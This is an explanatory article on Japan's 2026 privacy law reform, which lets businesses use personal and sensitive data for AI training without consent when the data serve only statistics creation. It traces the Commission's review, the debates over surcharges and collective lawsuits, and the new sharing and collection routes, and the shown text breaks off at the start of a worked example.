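# Japan's 2026 privacy law reform: personal data for AI development without consent

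## Japan's privacy law before the reform, and why AI training ran into it

On 9 January 2026 Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), published a plan to let businesses use personal data for some kinds of AI development without the consent of the people concerned. The plan, *Reform Policy for the Triennial Review* (2026), would let businesses share this data with one another, and collect already published information on matters such as illness or criminal record, if the data were used only to produce statistics, a category that can include AI development. It would also make serious violators surrender their gains. Parliament passed the resulting law on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it a week later as Act No. 56. According to *The 2026 Amended Personal Information Protection Act* (Watanabe, 2026), most of the law must take effect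 within two years of promulgation, and the old consent rules apply until it does.

### The law and its regulator

The pre-reform rules are in the *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), or APPI, Japan's general privacy statute. It has applied in full since April 2005, and parliament revised it in 2015, 2020 and 2021. It binds any business that uses a searchable database of personal information. Since the 2021 revision, a separate chapter has covered ministries, agencies and local governments. The APPI also covers a foreign company when it handles information about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services, as the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto explains in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator can therefore have authority over an American chatbot company.

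The Commission has existed since 2016. It writes binding rules on matters the statute leaves open, publishes guidelines, and supervises businesses. It has a staff of about 240, according to BUSINESS LAWYERS's *Professor Katsuya Uga on the 2026 APPI Amendment* (2026), an interview with an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo. When a business breaks the law, the Commission can give guidance, make a formal recommendation or issue an order, though it has very rarely issued one.

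Japan's privacy law regulates companies and public bodies differently. The Commission's *Rules under the APPI* (2025), a set of slides from its secretariat, describes the private-sector rules as mainly a matter between the parties, in which the business governs itself and the person concerned monitors it by receiving notices, giving or refusing consent, and asking to see or correct records. For a public body, the main test is whether it needs the information to carry out its legal duties, and consent matters less. So a ministry could already pass information on for a new purpose if the recipient would use it solely to make statistics or do academic research and this did not unjustly harm anyone's rights. The private-sector chapter had no such clause for statistics.

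### What counts as personal

The APPI defines personal information as information about a living individual that identifies that person, either by itself or when easily matched with other information. A name can identify someone, as can a code such as data made from a bodily feature or a number on a card issued to one person. Personal data is personal information in a database that lets users look up individuals. For example, a patient's name in a stray letter is personal information, but it is personal data only when it is in a database such as the hospital's record system. The limits on purpose and acquisition cover all personal information, while the ban on passing information to third parties covers only personal data.

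Sensitive information is personal information that could expose someone to discrimination or prejudice. The statute lists race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime, and the government can add others by cabinet order.

Other information about a person does not identify anyone by itself, such as a cookie ID (the label a website stores in a visitor's browser) and the browsing history attached to it. An advertising firm can hold years of this information without knowing whose it is. If the firm passes it to a shop that can match the ID to a customer account, the history becomes personal data for the shop. Article 31 requires a provider that expects such a match to check first that the person has agreed to it.

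### Where a business needed consent

The APPI does not require businesses to get consent before collecting ordinary personal information. A business must choose a purpose, tell the person what it is or publish it, and avoid deceit. Three rules require consent in other situations.

Under Article 18, a business needs a person's prior consent to use their data beyond the purpose it has stated. It may change that purpose without consent, but only to one reasonably related to the original. It was never very clear what counts as reasonably related, which matters a good deal to a company that collected data for one model and wants to reuse it for testing, fine-tuning or advertising. A business also needs prior consent to acquire sensitive information, under Article 20(2), and to provide personal data to a third party, under Article 27(1).

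The three articles share several exceptions. A business does not need consent when it acts on the basis of a law, or when it is helping a public body with its legal duties and asking for consent would interfere with them. It also does not need consent when consent is hard to get and the handling is necessary to protect life, body or property, or is specially required for public health or the sound upbringing of children. Universities and other academic institutions are also exempt when they handle data for research, unless the handling would unjustly harm people's rights. A company may give data to a university for research under this exemption, but a university that gives data to a company generally needs to be doing the research jointly with that company. None of these exceptions describes a company training a commercial model on its own account.

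Article 27 also provides other ways to share data without consent. A contractor that handles data on a client's behalf does not count as a third party, nor does a company that takes over a business in a merger. A defined group of companies can share data as joint users if they first make known which data they will share, with whom and for what purpose, and who is responsible for it. A business can also sometimes provide data unless the person objects, if it first files a notice with the Commission. This opt-out route excludes sensitive information, and according to Chambers, the Commission does not readily accept such filings where other routes are workable.

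The law has looser rules for two kinds of processed data. Anonymised data are records that a business has altered so that nobody can identify the person or restore the original. The business can give these to others without consent if it meets the Commission's standards, publishes what kinds of information they contain and how it will provide them, and labels them as anonymised. Pseudonymised data identify no one unless they are matched with other information. A company may freely change the purpose for which it uses them, so it can pseudonymise old customer records and train its own model on them. It may not try to re-identify or contact anyone, and it may not give the data to a third party unless a law provides for it, although this ban does not cover contractors and joint users.

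### Crawling the web

A developer can collect text for a large language model with a crawler, a program that visits web pages one after another and copies them. Collecting ordinary personal information, such as names, requires only a published purpose, but web pages also contain a lot of sensitive information. *The APPI Amendment Bill and Generative AI* (Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples: a blog about living with an illness, a social media post about religious belief, a news story mentioning a criminal record, and a support group's page describing someone's disability. Article 20(2) requires the developer to get consent from each of these people, and a crawl can cover billions of pages.

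Article 20(2) let a business acquire sensitive information without consent if it had been published by the person concerned, a public body, an academic institution, a news organisation or one of a few other listed publishers. A developer could therefore collect a patient's blog post about their own illness, or a newspaper's report of a conviction. This exception did not cover a post about the same illness by the patient's sister, or a stranger's forum post retelling the conviction. Whether a developer could lawfully copy a sentence depended on who had put it online, and there is no reliable way to establish that at the scale of a crawl.

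Filtering helps only partly, because Article 20(2) applies to the acquisition of data, and a filter normally runs on text that the developer has already downloaded. Photographs are even harder to filter, since they can reveal a disability or show someone at a religious ceremony without containing any text.

Uga makes the same case in the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview, arguing that crawlers cannot easily leave out sensitive information, that asking each person for consent is unrealistic, and that more conscientious companies hesitate more. This hesitation is plausible but hard to measure, because projects that never start leave no record. Watanabe and colleagues point out that the old law also did not make clear whether training a model on such text counted as "using" personal information, or whether a finished model "held" personal data.

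### The 2023 notice to OpenAI

The Commission publicly addressed the problem in June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 1 June it sent a notice to two OpenAI companies under Article 147, which lets it give guidance. It published a summary the next day in *Alerts on the Use of Generative AI Services* (2023). The Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform and Alerts* (2023) describes the notice as the first such guidance to a generative AI company.

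The Commission told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive information about ChatGPT's users, or about anyone else, without prior consent, unless one of the statutory exceptions applied. For data collected for machine learning it set out four steps:

1. Take the measures needed to keep sensitive information out of the material collected.
2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce whatever sensitive information may have got in.
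3. If some still comes to light, delete it or make the person unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before turning the material into a training dataset.
4. If the person concerned or a body such as the Commission asks OpenAI not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, comply unless there is a legitimate reason to refuse.

Unless it had a legitimate reason, OpenAI was also not allowed to handle sensitive information in prompts from users who had opted out of training. It had to tell both users and non-users, in Japanese, what it used their personal information for.

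On the same day, the Commission warned business users of such services that entering personal data into a chatbot without consent might break the law if the provider used the data for anything besides producing the answer. It said they should check that the provider would not train on the data.

The Commission said it might act again if new concerns arose, according to Reuters' *Japan privacy watchdog warns ChatGPT-maker OpenAI on user data* (2023). MLex's *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny* described the Commission as the second regulator in the world to move against OpenAI, but called its guidance "only a slap on the hand". Italy's authority had been tougher. It had temporarily halted generative AI services in the country and lifted the halt only after improvements in transparency and individual rights, according to a joint statement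 by the G7 privacy authorities that month. The authorities also stressed that existing law applied to generative AI.

The notice did not make crawling lawful, and it is a little inconsistent. It begins with a flat ban on acquiring sensitive information without consent, then explains what to do with the sensitive information that crawlers will collect anyway. A developer that followed all four steps could still have acquired some of it unlawfully. The Commission had little choice, since guidance cannot change a statute, and the steps were probably about as much as anyone could ask of a crawler's operator. But Watanabe and colleagues are right that the steps left it as uncertain as before whether a developer could lawfully gather such material from the open web at all.

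### Pooling records

The law also restricts training on data that organizations share directly with developers. Suppose ten hospitals want to give their patient records to a developer that is building a diagnostic model. Each hospital would be providing personal data to a third party, so Article 27(1) requires consent from every patient. The developer would be acquiring medical histories, so Article 20(2) also applies. If the hospitals collected the records only to treat people, the transfer probably goes beyond the stated purpose, and Article 18 applies too. If each hospital has 100,000 patients, the hospitals would have to seek consent from up to a million people, many of whom will have moved since their last visit.

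In its 2025 slides, the Commission saw a growing need for several businesses to share their data and analyse them together. Uga describes the consent rule as a shackle on companies that need large datasets to train AI.

The existing routes fitted such projects badly. Hiring the developer as a contractor avoids Article 27(1), but a contractor may use the records only for its client's job, and a developer usually wants a model it can sell to others. According to Legal 500's *Japan*, an April 2026 guide, the legal uncertainties that had troubled AI development included whether an AI provider's handling of data counts as work on someone else's behalf. Anonymising the records first was lawful, but Watanabe and colleagues object that it costs money and loses information. The loss can be serious for pooled data. If two hospitals treated the same patient, their records are hard to join once each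 hospital has removed the details that linked them.

How much this should count against the old rules depends on the purpose of consent. The Commission's *Planning and Carrying Out Policies on Personal Information* (2025) sorts the views of the experts its secretariat consulted into two broad positions. The first is that asking people for consent is a way to make businesses handle data properly, and matters most where the handling affects the person directly. The second is that people have a right to decide what happens to information about them, whether or not it harms them. Most of the experts thought generative AI training needed no involvement from the individual, because it produces numerical parameters that contain no personal information. Some wanted people to have a say in whether AI trains on their information.

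The majority's premise is open to doubt. In its 2023 alerts, the Commission itself warned that personal information typed into a chatbot might be used for training and then appear in the chatbot's answers, accurately or not. The G7 authorities' concerns included attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data.

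## From the review of 2023 to the government's plan of January 2026

When parliament amended the APPI in 2020, it told the government to re-examine the law every three years in light of international trends, new technology and the industries growing out of it. The government must act on the results only if it sees a need. On 15 November 2023, the Commission opened the triennial review that led to the 2026 law. In slides from August 2024, Watanabe and colleagues predicted that, if all went smoothly, the government would promulgate an amending law in 2025.

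The year's delay seems to have had little to do with AI. Business groups welcomed the idea of AI development without consent, and many others the Commission consulted would accept it with conditions. The harder dispute was over penalties and lawsuits against businesses that broke the rules.

### The interim report and the expert panel

The Commission heard from trade bodies and scholars over the following months and published an interim report on 27 June 2024. Its topics included children's data, remedies for individuals, surcharges, criminal penalties and uses of data that might not need consent. In line with the existing exceptions, the Commission still reasoned that data could be used without consent if the use was valuable to society or served the public interest.

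The public had about a month to comment. According to the Commission's *Next Steps in the Triennial Review* (January 2025), 72 organisations and 1,659 individuals sent in 2,448 comments. Of these, 1,486 were about generative AI and 48 about remedies for individuals. Only 52, or about 2%, were about surcharges, which businesses fought over for the next year and a half. The Commission sorted the comments only by topic, so the figures don't show how many people wanted looser rules for AI and how many wanted stricter ones.

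The Commission set aside two proposals because it thought they would affect businesses and individuals so much that it needed to gather more opinions first, according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025). The first was a surcharge, an administrative fine based on what a violator had gained. The second was collective lawsuits, in which a government-certified consumer organisation asks a court to stop an unlawful practice or to make a company compensate many victims at once. Japan already allowed such suits in consumer law, for example against unfair contract terms. The Commission gave both proposals to an expert panel, which met seven times between July and December 2024.

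The panel's report of 25 December 2024 set out how each system might work and the arguments for and against it, but did not settle either question. For the surcharge, it outlined four types of violation and several limits, which would exempt businesses that had taken proper care, small cases and cases where nobody's rights had been harmed. One respondent to a later consultation thought these limits tight enough to win broad support, and wanted to remove some of them at the next review. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a lobby group for internet and technology companies, complained that the outline's range of cases was extremely wide and had no limits at all.

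### A new reason for dropping consent

While the panel was meeting, the Commission also reconsidered what a privacy law is for, as some people had asked it to do because AI was spreading so quickly. In November and December 2024, its secretariat interviewed 11 scholars and 17 business, consumer and other groups about four risks to people: being assessed and treated accordingly, being approached directly, having others learn their private affairs, and losing control of their own data. According to the secretariat's summary, most interviewees thought all four mattered and wanted a balanced response.

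The Commission drew a new test from these interviews and proposed it in its paper of 22 January 2025. The test is whether a use of data directly affects the rights and interests of the person concerned. The Commission reasoned that a use might not need consent if it produces only a general pattern that no longer corresponds to any individual, and gave AI development "that can be classed as statistics creation" as an example. The interim report's approach would have required a developer to point to some benefit to society, whereas the new test allows a company to train a model purely for profit, as long as the training does not directly affect the people in the data.

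The idea therefore dates from January 2025, although commentators usually cite the Commission's consolidated paper of 5 March. A paper of 5 February added the main conditions. Businesses would have to publish what they were doing, agree in writing that the transfer was only for creating statistics, and use the data for nothing else. In March the Commission combined these proposals with others on children, face data, contractors and enforcement. It still had no proposal on surcharges or collective lawsuits, and said in its slides of April 2025 that discussion needed to continue on whether to introduce them.

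One respondent objected to the new test, arguing that if people should have a say when the handling of data directly affects them, the Commission ought to start with profiling, in which a company infers someone's traits or tastes from data and may treat them differently as a result. The Commission had left profiling for later. The objection seems logically sound to me, and the Commission had little excuse for the delay, since in September 2024 it had cited the spread of profiling as a reason to update the law.

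### What business groups, consumer groups and scholars wanted

By April 2025, eight scholars and 22 organisations had responded to the Commission's proposals. The Commission printed their opinions without names in a summary, but two business groups' submissions are public.

Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, wrote that the debate had finally reached its starting line. It supported the exemption but wanted it widened. It argued that a company that received data for statistics creation should be able to pass it on to another company under the same condition, and that a company that collected already published sensitive information should not have to announce the collection. Keidanren also said that companies testing an idea before launch may not want to reveal their partners.

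JANE supported the exemption too, and described what its members hoped to do with it:

- A firm that processes data for several hospitals and care homes could combine their records and train a model that suggests diets and exercise.
- Competing companies could train a shared fraud detector on records of honest and dishonest customers.
- Companies in one group could pool their customer records to build an advertising algorithm, provided the algorithm kept no link to any individual.

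The advertising example is a long way from medical research, and it shows how much depends on the meaning of "statistics creation".

Keidanren asked only for a separate and careful discussion of enforcement, while JANE strongly opposed the surcharge. JANE argued that Japan had not yet built a proper framework for using data, so fines would just make companies more timid. It added that nobody had shown which violations the existing penalties failed to deter. If the problem was brokers who sell lists of names to criminals, it said, the government should look for a way to target those brokers.

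Another respondent answered the first argument by pointing to the United States, where federal and Californian authorities can impose civil penalties for privacy violations and companies still use data more than anywhere else. That is decent evidence against the claim that fines stifle data use in general, but it does not answer JANE's request for specific cases. The Commission gave its best reply later, in slides of 27 January 2026, where it noted that under the old law a business that stopped its violation when the Commission told it to could keep everything it had earned.

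Several respondents would accept the exemption only if penalties came with it. They argued that a company handing over data cannot know in advance whether the recipient will use it only for statistics, so penalties are needed to deter misuse. They also expected the exemption to lead to much larger transfers, which would make abuse more damaging. One respondent described the exemption, the surcharge and collective lawsuits as a single package that the government should not split up. Another cited a case under the law on door-to-door and similar sales, in which a violator paid a fine of 3 million yen and kept billions of yen in unlawful gains.

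Others doubted that penalties would be enough. One argued that some recipients would never intend to follow the rules, and that only businesses with certified management systems should receive data. Another wanted impact assessments, notice to the people concerned and a right to opt out. Some respondents opposed the exemption outright or called it premature. One respondent, probably a medical association, objected that hospitals handle records strictly even when treating patients. It argued that letting businesses pass on named patients' records after merely publishing a notice would be extremely dangerous and could destroy patients' trust in their doctors.

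### Why no bill came in 2025

The Commission's published chronology gives no reason for the missed year. Fumio Shimpo, a law scholar who was among the eight respondents, wrote in *Law Reform Perspectives on the Act on the Protection of Personal Information in Japan* that the preparations had met complications, such as business opposition to the surcharge. That opposition is the most likely explanation. In late April 2025, well into that year's ordinary session of parliament, the Commission had still not decided whether to include a surcharge.

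The government's wider plans for data probably contributed. In December 2024 it had set up a study group on rules for using data in areas such as medicine, finance and industry, and JANE and others wanted it to consider the privacy reform together with that work. The cabinet did so in several policy documents it approved on 13 June 2025, and the Commission's reform policy quotes the relevant passages. In its annual economic plan, the cabinet called for a "virtuous cycle" between data and AI, aimed to submit new data legislation to the next ordinary session, and described the APPI amendment as support for it. By then a bill in 2025 was no longer realistic.

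In its regulatory reform plan, the cabinet told the Commission to prepare looser consent rules and stronger enforcement together, so that the law would be balanced as a whole. In its digital policy plan, it listed surcharges, orders and criminal penalties as possible tools, but wanted to avoid an undue chilling effect on the economy. So the cabinet kept the exemption and penalties in one package, as the consumer side had asked, while accepting the business side's main worry. None of the quoted passages mentions collective lawsuits.

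On 23 December 2025 the cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan, a national strategy required by Japan's AI promotion law. Under the heading of accelerating AI use, the cabinet told the Commission to work on effective enforcement and on consent rules that would make AI development easier where it can count as statistics creation, and to aim for an early bill. The Commission had published this idea eleven months earlier. The plan made a privacy bill part of the government's AI programme. When the secretariat presented the reform in January 2026, it quoted the AI Basic Plan in its slides but none of the June decisions.

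This closeness to government policy is a little uncomfortable for an independent regulator. In the spring of 2025, one respondent had already questioned whether the Commission's consultations gave civil society a fair hearing, and reminded the Commission that it is independent. Still, the AI Basic Plan contained no requests on consent beyond what the Commission had already proposed.

### The policy of 9 January 2026

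The Commission published its reform policy seventeen days after the AI Basic Plan. It has four parts:

1. **Data use.** Businesses would not need consent for statistics creation, and the consent rules would also loosen for uses that clearly match a person's wishes, for protecting life or public health, and for research by hospitals.
2. **Rules matched to risk.** The law would give more protection to children under 16 and to face data, revise the duties of contractors, and relax the duty to notify people of low-risk data leaks.
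3. **Improper use.** Businesses could not misuse or deceitfully obtain contact details and identifiers such as cookie IDs, and those selling data under the opt-out route would have to check who the buyer was and what the buyer wanted it for.
4. **Enforcement.** The Commission could issue orders sooner and impose surcharges, and criminal penalties would become heavier.

The exemption in the first part depends on a guarantee that the data will be used only to create statistics. The Commission again did not explain which AI development counts as creating statistics. As in March 2025, it left the scope to its own rules, but this time it added that the rules would cover only handling with little risk of harm to people's rights and interests.

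The other main changes since March 2025 concerned enforcement and contractors:

| Topic | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge | Undecided | Adopted for a list of acts |
| Collective lawsuits | Undecided | Dropped from this reform |
| Simpler reporting of data leaks to the Commission | Proposed | Left for further study |
| Contractors | A general plan to review their duties | Specific duties and exemptions |

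The Commission limited the surcharge to five acts by businesses: giving personal information to someone likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, using the information on such a person's behalf, obtaining personal information by deceit and using it, giving personal data to a third party without the required consent, and breaking the conditions of the statistics exemption. The surcharge would apply only to cases involving more than 1,000 people.

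The list does not include careless security, and Uga objects that a company could spend too little on security, undercut its competitors, leak its customers' data and still keep the money it saved.

Neither side got all it wanted. JANE had opposed any surcharge and the new rules on face data and cookie IDs, but the policy included all three. The respondents who wanted a penalty to deter recipients got one, because abuse of the statistics exemption was among the five acts. But the policy left out the collective lawsuits they wanted, and it still had no rules on profiling.

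### The argument over collective lawsuits

The Commission gave two reasons for dropping collective lawsuits: the state of cooperation between the parties involved, and the unresolved question of how lawsuits designed for consumer law would fit a statute that protects individuals' rights. Instead, it wanted companies and individuals to communicate better, with consumer organisations listening to people's concerns, and it promised to improve its telephone advice line. The Commission also wrote that it had recommended the lawsuits in March 2025, but at that point it had only called for more discussion. In an interview with BUSINESS LAWYERS on 28 May 2026, Uga agreed with his interviewer that opposition from business had stopped the lawsuits from being introduced.

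In its submission, JANE made the business case against letting consumer organisations sue to stop a practice. It argued that an outsider can judge a misleading advertisement or an unfair contract term by reading it, but needs expertise and a detailed investigation to tell whether a company is handling data unlawfully. Consumer organisations might therefore suspect a company that had done nothing wrong and disrupt its business by sending it demands under threat of a lawsuit.

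On compensation, JANE argued that existing law covered enough. Consumer organisations could claim damages for distress if the victims had also lost money or the company had acted deliberately. This excluded only leaks that a company caused by negligence and that cost consumers no money. JANE wanted to see how the existing rules worked before they were extended.

This is a weak point in JANE's case, because that gap probably includes many ordinary data leaks. As another respondent explained, a leak typically does a little harm to many people. Collective lawsuits exist for cases like this, where hardly any victims will sue for such a small sum and the harm is hard to prove, so they get nothing.

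Uga addressed the fear that the new right would lead to a flood of abusive lawsuits. He gave figures from earlier reforms:

- Businesses and officials had expected many lawsuits under Japan's freedom of information law, but there have been fewer than 20 a year on average.
- Certified consumer organisations bring about five suits a year to stop unlawful practices.
- They bring about one a year to establish that a company owes compensation to a group of consumers.

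He added that business had predicted a similar flood in 2015, when parliament let individuals sue to enforce their requests to see or correct their data, but that none had come in almost ten years. He also thought the Commission had too few staff to catch every violation and needed private organisations to help.

These figures make a flood of lawsuits look very unlikely, but JANE was also worried about the demands that companies receive before anyone goes to court, which court statistics do not count. The figures also weaken Uga's second argument, because consumer organisations that bring only about six cases a year under the existing system might not add much to the Commission's enforcement. Uga himself noted that people now criticise the system for being used too little. The best argument for the lawsuits is probably that they could compensate victims, whereas a surcharge only takes money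 from the violator.

### Press reports and the change of session

In January 2026 the Commission published a plan and still had to work out the legal text, but MLex's *Japan to amend data privacy law to facilitate AI training* (2026) reported that it had finalised "a draft amendment" and referred to it as a bill. The surcharge is an administrative measure, and a business can owe it without committing a crime, for example by giving personal data to a third party without the required consent, but MLex described fines proportionate to the profits from "criminal activity".

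The Legal Wire's *Japan will submit bill to ease personal information rules*, a short digest written partly or wholly with AI, reported that developers would not need consent to train AI on information such as criminal records, medical histories and race. It omitted the condition that the data be used only to create statistics, and the rule that developers could collect sensitive information themselves only if it was published, though a hospital could give them unpublished records. The digest was right that medical histories were affected, but a reader could easily conclude that all AI training was now exempt from the consent requirement.

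The law firm Nishimura & Asahi gave a more accurate account in an English newsletter on 20 January. The firm included the condition on statistics creation and explained that more detailed rules would set further conditions.

The Legal Wire also reported that the government would submit the bill to the ordinary session of parliament opening on 23 January. In its policy, the Commission had promised only an early submission. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi dissolved the lower house on the day the session opened, which ended the session, and an election followed on 8 February. The bill went instead to the special session that Japan's constitution requires after such an election.

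The election explains the change of session, but probably only part of the wait until April. When the Commission published its policy, two weeks before the ordinary session, it still had to draft the amendments, reach agreement with the parties involved and coordinate the bill with the government's other data legislation. The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026.

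## The bill of April 2026: using personal data for AI without consent

Parliament passed the government's bill without amendment, so the clauses that the cabinet approved on 7 April 2026 will take effect. The statistics exemption is in two new articles of the APPI. Article 30-2(1) lets a business collect sensitive information that is already public (the collection route), and Articles 30-2(5) and 31-3 let a business provide data to another organisation (the sharing route). Neither route requires consent from the people concerned, as long as the data are used only for statistics creation, which roughly means analysing a large amount of information to find patterns that are not about any individual.

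In a guide to the enacted law, Watanabe warns against confusing the two routes, because only the collection route requires the data to be public. A developer may not take patient records from a hospital's private system, but the hospital may supply them.

### Collecting sensitive information that is already public

Article 30-2(1) lifts the consent rule in Article 20(2) if the business meets four conditions:

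1. It will use the information only for statistics creation, for supplying it to others through the sharing route, or for both.
2. It needs to handle the information for that purpose.
3. The information is public when the business collects it.
4. It has already published its name, the work it plans to do (or the fact that it will supply the information to others) and any further details that the Commission rules require.

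The purpose condition covers everything the business intends to do with the information, as Watanabe explains in a clause-by-clause commentary of May 2026. A company that wants to train a model on web pages and also keep them for marketing therefore cannot use the exemption, even for the training.

Whether information is public depends on the moment of collection. A fact that a company takes from a private database falls outside the route, even if a newspaper has published it. Watanabe and colleagues think the route probably also excludes posts visible only to some users and posts already deleted when the crawler arrives.

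The new provision covers posts that the old exception left out, such as a sister's post about a patient or a stranger's account of someone's conviction. The developer therefore no longer has to establish who posted each piece of information.

In return, the developer has to publish a notice identifying itself, a requirement the government kept despite Keidanren's objection. The developer does not have to contact anyone individually, so people will learn of the collection only if they come across the notice. In an April guide to the bill, Watanabe's law firm expected the notice to cover the sources, the kinds of information, the planned work, any sharing and a contact point. The Commission was still drafting the exact contents in autumn 2026.

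### Providing data to another organisation

The sharing route lifts two rules for the provider: the ban on third-party provision without consent in Article 27(1), and the ban in Article 18 on using data beyond their stated purpose. It also lets the recipient acquire sensitive information without consent, as the Commission's secretariat notes in its outline of 1 October 2026. Hospitals with unpublished patient records can therefore use it. The conditions in Article 30-2(5) are:

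1. The recipient will use the data only for statistics creation.
2. The recipient needs the data for that purpose.
3. Both sides have published both their names, the planned work and any further details that the Commission rules require.
4. Both sides have agreed in writing, on paper or electronically, that the provision takes place under Article 30-2(5).

The recipient must be a public body or a business covered by the APPI, and the provider must not have received the data through the sharing route.

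The condition on purpose applies to the recipient, so a hospital that shares records can still use them to treat patients. The provider therefore has to rely on what the recipient tells it, as respondents to the 2025 consultation had warned.

The written agreement does little to solve this problem. By law, it only has to make clear which provision the parties are relying on. Watanabe advises them to also include the data items, the permitted handling, security measures and bans on other uses. In its outline, the secretariat calls it "desirable" for the provider to check and record what the recipient will create, which data items that requires, and what safeguards the recipient has. A careless hospital can skip all this and still meet the formal conditions with a single sentence in a contract.

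Article 31-3 extends the sharing route to information that does not identify anyone while the provider holds it, such as browsing history attached to a cookie ID. An advertising firm can give such history to a shop without the usual check that the shop's customers have consented, if the shop will use it only for statistics creation and both companies have met the conditions on notice and agreement. Once the shop has matched the history to its customers, it may not use the result for anything else, such as choosing which customers see an advertisement.

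A company can still hire a developer as a contractor without any public notice, but it must choose the developer carefully and monitor its handling of the data. Under the Commission's existing guidance, a contractor may combine several clients' data to enlarge the sample for one set of statistics, but it may not match the clients' records person by person. The sharing route removes the duty to supervise, because the developer becomes an independent party with legal duties of its own. Watanabe doubts that the sharing route always reduces the total burden, and advises companies to consider first whether a contractor would be enough. This is sound advice for a single company that wants a model for its own use, but it helps less when a developer wants to build a product from several companies' data and sell it.

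### When a business "needs" the data

Under both routes, the business handling the data must need them to create statistics. This condition is the main legal limit on how much personal detail a shared dataset can include. The law doesn't require anyone to remove names before sharing, and much of the debate in parliament was over named medical records.

The government argued that a general duty to remove names would burden providers such as hospitals too heavily. Names are easy to delete from a table, but much of the data is unstructured. A doctor's free-text notes, for example, might mention a patient, a relative and an employer in one paragraph. However, the government also told parliament that a provider breaks the law if it hands over names that are clearly unnecessary for the work and easy to delete.

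The secretariat's October outline is slightly more precise. It rules out providing data that carry a high risk of harm, are not needed by the recipient, and are not technically difficult to delete. Unneeded data can therefore still be shared if they are low-risk or hard to delete. This is practical, but a hospital with well-organised records may have to delete more than one with messy records. Providers also have little reason to improve their deletion tools if doing so would mean they had to delete more.

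The test is harder to apply to a crawler. Training a general language model does not require information about any particular person's illness, so on a very strict reading the collection route would never cover a crawl. The government cannot have intended this, since it wrote the exemption with AI development in mind. Watanabe and colleagues suggest a more workable reading, in which developers may not seek out sensitive information and should filter out what they can, but may rely on the exemption for what inevitably remains. They add that the four steps in the Commission's 2023 notice to OpenAI should continue to guide developers.

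The Commission plans to explain the test of need in its guidelines rather than binding rules. Guidelines are easier to revise as filtering tools improve, but they give businesses less certainty.

### Duties while a business holds the data

Data obtained through the exemption stay tied to the work announced in the public notice, without the usual freedom to move to a related purpose:

| | Business that collected public information | Business that received shared data |
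|---|---|---|
| Keeping the notice up | For as long as it handles the information | For as long as it handles the data |
| Changing the announced work | It must publish the change first | It and the provider must both publish the change first |
| Using the data | Only for the announced work or sharing | Only for the announced work |
| Passing the data on | Only through the sharing route, and only if its notice mentions this | Not allowed |

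Small exceptions apply, for example where another law requires the business to use or disclose the data. A business that only changes its name can update the notice promptly afterwards. Contractors can still process the data on a business's behalf.

The rule on changes gives data providers some power. If a developer wants to train a different model on records it received from a hospital, the hospital must also publish the change, and it can refuse. A developer that collected its data by crawling the web needs no one's agreement, and can apparently train a different model after updating its notice, as long as the new work is also statistics creation.

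The law also bars recipients from passing the data on, which Keidanren had wanted it to allow. One company can collect sensitive information from the public web and supply it to a second, but the second cannot share it further. These limits cover copies and processed versions that still concern a living individual. They also cover partly processed information that no longer counts as personal data, because otherwise a recipient could alter a dataset slightly and sell it.

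Businesses on both routes must keep the data secure, supervise their staff and contractors, and deal with complaints. The duty to delete data comes in a less obvious way. In its October outline, the secretariat treats work as statistics creation only if the business has arrangements to:

- prevent other uses of the data;
- prevent unlawful sharing;
- keep the data secure and stop anyone from restoring the original data;
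- delete data it no longer needs.

If the final rules keep this approach, a developer with no arrangements for deletion would probably fall outside the exemption altogether.

The consequences of a mistake depend on when it happens. If a business never met the conditions, for example because it published no notice, the old consent rules applied instead of the exemption. A hospital that provided data to a third party in that position has violated Article 27(1). If a business met the conditions but later used the data for something else, it has violated Article 30-2 itself. Either breach can lead to a surcharge if the case meets the other requirements.

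### Recipients and servers abroad

A developer outside Japan can receive data through the sharing route if its data protection systems meet standards in the Commission rules. The business sending the data must take steps to ensure that the recipient maintains these protections, and must publish information about those steps. Article 28 normally requires the sender to give such information only to individuals who ask for it.

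Watanabe writes that these duties replace the usual principle of consent to foreign transfers, whereas the government told parliament that the exemption does not loosen the existing transfer rules. These statements can be reconciled because Article 28 already excuses a business from getting separate consent to a foreign transfer if the recipient has adequate systems. Without the exemption, the business still needs consent, or some other legal basis, to give the data to any third party. The exemption removes this second requirement, but it does not help a foreign company without adequate systems.

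Many Japanese developers will also train their models on foreign cloud servers. The government said that if a foreign state might access the data there, the developer must either inform people and obtain their consent, or control the risk through its contract with the cloud company and its supervision of that company. Obtaining consent is unrealistic for a web crawl or a large set of patient records, so developers will mostly rely on contracts. Because a contract cannot bind a foreign government, technical protection such as encryption will probably matter more.

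Watanabe and colleagues also leave open whether the collection route covers data stored on foreign servers, and how developers should reconcile it with foreign privacy laws. The exemption lifts only Japanese rules, so a Japanese developer that crawls French websites may still have to comply with European law.

### What individuals can still demand

People can complain to a business about how it handles their data, and they keep their rights under Article 35 to demand that a business stop using their data, delete it or stop providing it to others. According to the secretariat's outline, they can demand that a business that collects or receives data under the exemption stop using it or delete it, and that a business that supplies the data stop providing it.

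Under Article 35, adults can opt out only if they have a legal ground, such as unlawful handling, a serious leak, the business no longer needing the data, or likely harm to their rights or legitimate interests. A patient who simply does not want AI trained on their records probably cannot stop a transfer that meets all the conditions. The reform creates a broader right to stop the use of face data and of data about children under 16, so parents may be able to withdraw a child's records where an adult patient could not withdraw their own.

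People named on crawled web pages may also be unable to rely on Article 35, which covers only data in a database that lets users look up individuals. A developer might argue that billions of pages of raw text are not such a database. Watanabe and colleagues argue that developers using the exemption should still honour requests not to collect sensitive information from particular sites, as OpenAI was told to do in the 2023 notice, but the new articles do not require this.

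A developer can delete a record from a dataset, but the government acknowledged in parliament that no general technique can prove that a trained model retains nothing from that record. A person who finds the notice after training has finished may therefore get their record deleted without knowing whether the model still contains traces of it.

### An example: a developer crawling the web

Suppose a company in Tokyo wants to train a general Japanese language model on two billion public web pages. Some of those pages will mention people's illnesses, religious beliefs and criminal convictions.

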